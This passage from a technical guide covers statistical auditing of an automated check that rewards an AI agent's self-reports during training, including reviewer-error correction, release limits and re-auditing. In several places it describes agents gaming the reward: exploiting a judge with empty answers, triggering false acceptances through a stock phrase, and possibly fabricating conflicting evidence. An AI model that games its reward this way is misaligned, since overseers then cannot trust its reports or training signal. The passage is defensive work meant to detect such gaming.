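Anglin found that accurate intervals also need a multiplier based on the number of groups, which is 2.01 for 50 tasks and 2.26 for ten, instead of 1.96. If the team has enough tasks, it can avoid both adjustments by drawing at most one report from each. It should then weight each report by the number of penalties on its task, because otherwise a task with one penalty would count as much as a task with 40.

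If the number of reports varies a lot between tasks, the team can use the *clustered standard error*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for benchmark scores. It adds a term to the ordinary standard error for every pair of results from the same task, so it grows when results within a task resemble each other. Another option is a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly samples whole tasks at random, with repeats, recalculates the rate for each sample and gives the range containing the middle 95% of those rates.

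### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers are also a kind of test, with their own false positives and false negatives. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to correct for such errors when estimating how common a disease is. For the audit of penalties, the formula is

corrected share = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

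In this formula, p is the share of reports that reviewers call truthful, sensitivity is the proportion of truthful reports they recognise, and specificity is the proportion of untrue reports they recognise. The arithmetic is the same as in the backward correction of rewards, and the denominator is the reviewers' own J.

To measure the reviewers' accuracy, the team secretly adds reports whose truth it already knows. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90 of 100 truthful reports and 95 of 100 untrue ones. The corrected share of penalties that are false is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 11.8%. The estimate falls from 153 false penalties to 120 because most penalties are correct, and reviewers wrongly excuse 5% of the correct ones.

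The correction makes the estimate less certain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a variance formula with three parts, one for the audit and one for each of the reviewers' two error rates. With these numbers the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 19%. Most of the added uncertainty comes from the 100 untrue test reports. If the team can prepare only 200 test reports, about 170 of them should be untrue. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a general method for dividing such a test set.

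These intervals are rough. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of a scientific paper overlap, but computed its intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole papers and the judge's error rates together. A training team could do the same with tasks in place of papers, which would also account for clustering.

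With too few test cases, the correction can make the estimate worse. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) based one of its specificity estimates on only three cases, and three of the four rates that depended on it came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

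In the test, reviewers called 10% of truthful reports untrue. At that rate, they should have called about 20 of the 200 accepted reports untrue in the audit. They called only four untrue, so the formula estimates that −9% of accepted reports are untrue, which is impossible. The likely explanation is that truthful reports are easier to recognise when the check has accepted them. The team therefore needs one set of test reports that resemble the penalised reports and another that resemble the accepted ones.

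If reviewers call just 1% of truthful accepted reports untrue, about two of the four accepted reports they marked untrue are probably reviewer mistakes. The corrected share of accepted reports that are untrue is then 1.1%, and b falls from 17% to about 10%. With so few cases, having a third person recheck all four makes more sense than relying on a formula.

### A release rule

The team must now decide whether to use the check for reward. It should set its limits before seeing the results and apply them to the unfavourable end of each interval, so that a poor check doesn't pass just because the audit was small. The table applies one possible rule to the invented case, using intervals that allow for clustering where they are available.

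| Limit | Result | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| J is above 0 | Met: at least 0.51 | Theory and experiments |
| J is above 0.5 | Barely met | Judgement |
| False-penalty rate is below 5% on average | Met: at most 4.8% | Judgement |
| The same limit for each task type | Not met for web research: 6% to 13% | Judgement |
| No single task is above 20% | Task counts needed | Evidence that faults concentrate; the figure is judgement |
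| The agent can't learn to trigger false acceptances | Read the four cases | Experiments |

The requirement that J be above 0 has the best support, since Rad and colleagues found that training made the model worse when J was negative. The 0.5 minimum relies on their rough estimate that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps. A team with plenty of computing time might accept a lower J.

No experiment shows that 5% is a safe false-penalty rate, and in Rad and colleagues' theory, false penalties matter at any rate above zero. Late in training, without false acceptances or a KL penalty, the share of wrong attempts after t steps is proportional to 1/t² if there are no false penalties and to 1/t if there are any. Cutting that share to a hundredth of its current value would then take about ten times as many steps without false penalties and a hundred times as many with them. A team might reasonably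 start with a limit of 5% and lower it as the agent improves.

In the earlier example of vague reports, specific claims were worth making only if the false-penalty rate was below 10%, which suggests another limit. The range for web research extends above and below 10%, but the support for this limit is weak because the effect is untested.

The team needs a limit on each task's false-penalty rate because an average can hide a few very bad tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of false acceptances in which repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of them. But the team can't judge each task by the upper end of its interval. A task with eight truthful reports and no false penalties could still have a rate as high as 31%, so nearly every task would fail.

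A better method starts from what the team knows about other tasks. Suppose the team adds ten imaginary truthful reports to each task's real ones, penalised at the average rate of about 4%. A task with no false penalties in eight real reports then has an estimated rate of 0.4/18, or 2%. With one false penalty the estimate is 8%, and with five it is 30%, which is over the limit. Ten is a judgement, but the team could instead estimate the number from how much rates vary between tasks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends using prior information in this way when a sample contains no errors, and warns that upper 95% limits can backfire when used in later decisions.

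What to do with a task over the limit depends on the cause:

| What the team finds | Action |
|---|---|
| A known fault, such as a missing package | Repair it and repeat the reference-fix and no-edit runs |
| Verdicts that vary for no known reason | Quarantine the check |
| A server fault that spoiled some attempts | Mask those attempts |
| A log that supports the report and a final state that contradicts it | Give the report a neutral reward |

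A *neutral reward* here is the average report reward among the other attempts in the group, so it neither encourages nor discourages the report. Unlike masking the whole attempt, it leaves the reward for the work in place. The team should track how often reports receive a neutral reward, since an agent might learn to create conflicting evidence when its report would otherwise fail.

In the invented case, the team could sensibly start using the check for coding reports, with the repeat run and log lookup built in. Even allowing for clustering, their false-penalty rate would then be below 2%. Web-research reports should get a neutral reward until the team finds out why 40% of the audited penalties were wrong. One possible cause is that the check opens the live page instead of the copy the agent saw.

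Before starting, the team should also read the four false acceptances. They are too few to give a precise rate, but they may share a pattern. If three contain the same stock phrase, for example, the agent could learn to exploit it, so the team should fix the fault before using the check, even if J is well above its limit.

### Measuring again as training proceeds

These estimates describe the reports the agent wrote at one stage of training. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates can change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An agent that moves on to harder tasks could therefore be wrongly penalised more often, even if the check stays the same.

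Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates, or J with an interval, for the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is useful for publishing results, but a team that waits until the end may discover a problem too late. In one run they describe, which used the model's own majority answer as the reference, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, models learned to exploit a judge within about 170 steps, mostly by giving empty answers.

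Those examples involve weaker verifiers than a check that reads logs and reruns tests, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest measuring every hundred steps or so at first. Reviewers can't audit 400 reports that often, but they could read 50 recently penalised reports and 50 recently accepted ones. The team can also track how often repeating the check changes its verdict, which needs no reviewers.

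A small audit is best used to decide whether a full one is needed. Suppose reviewers find that 12 of 50 new penalties were for truthful reports, or 24%, compared with 15% in the first audit. The interval runs from 14% to 37%, so the false share may not have changed. The result would still justify a full audit of recent reports. If that audit puts the false-penalty rate over the limit, the team can make the reward for reports neutral and continue training on the work itself.

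The team should also keep a few hundred old reports with their logs and saved files, and rerun the check on them at each audit. If the verdicts change, the check or its environment has changed. If the verdicts stay the same while the error rate on new reports rises, the agent's reports or the mix of tasks has probably changed.
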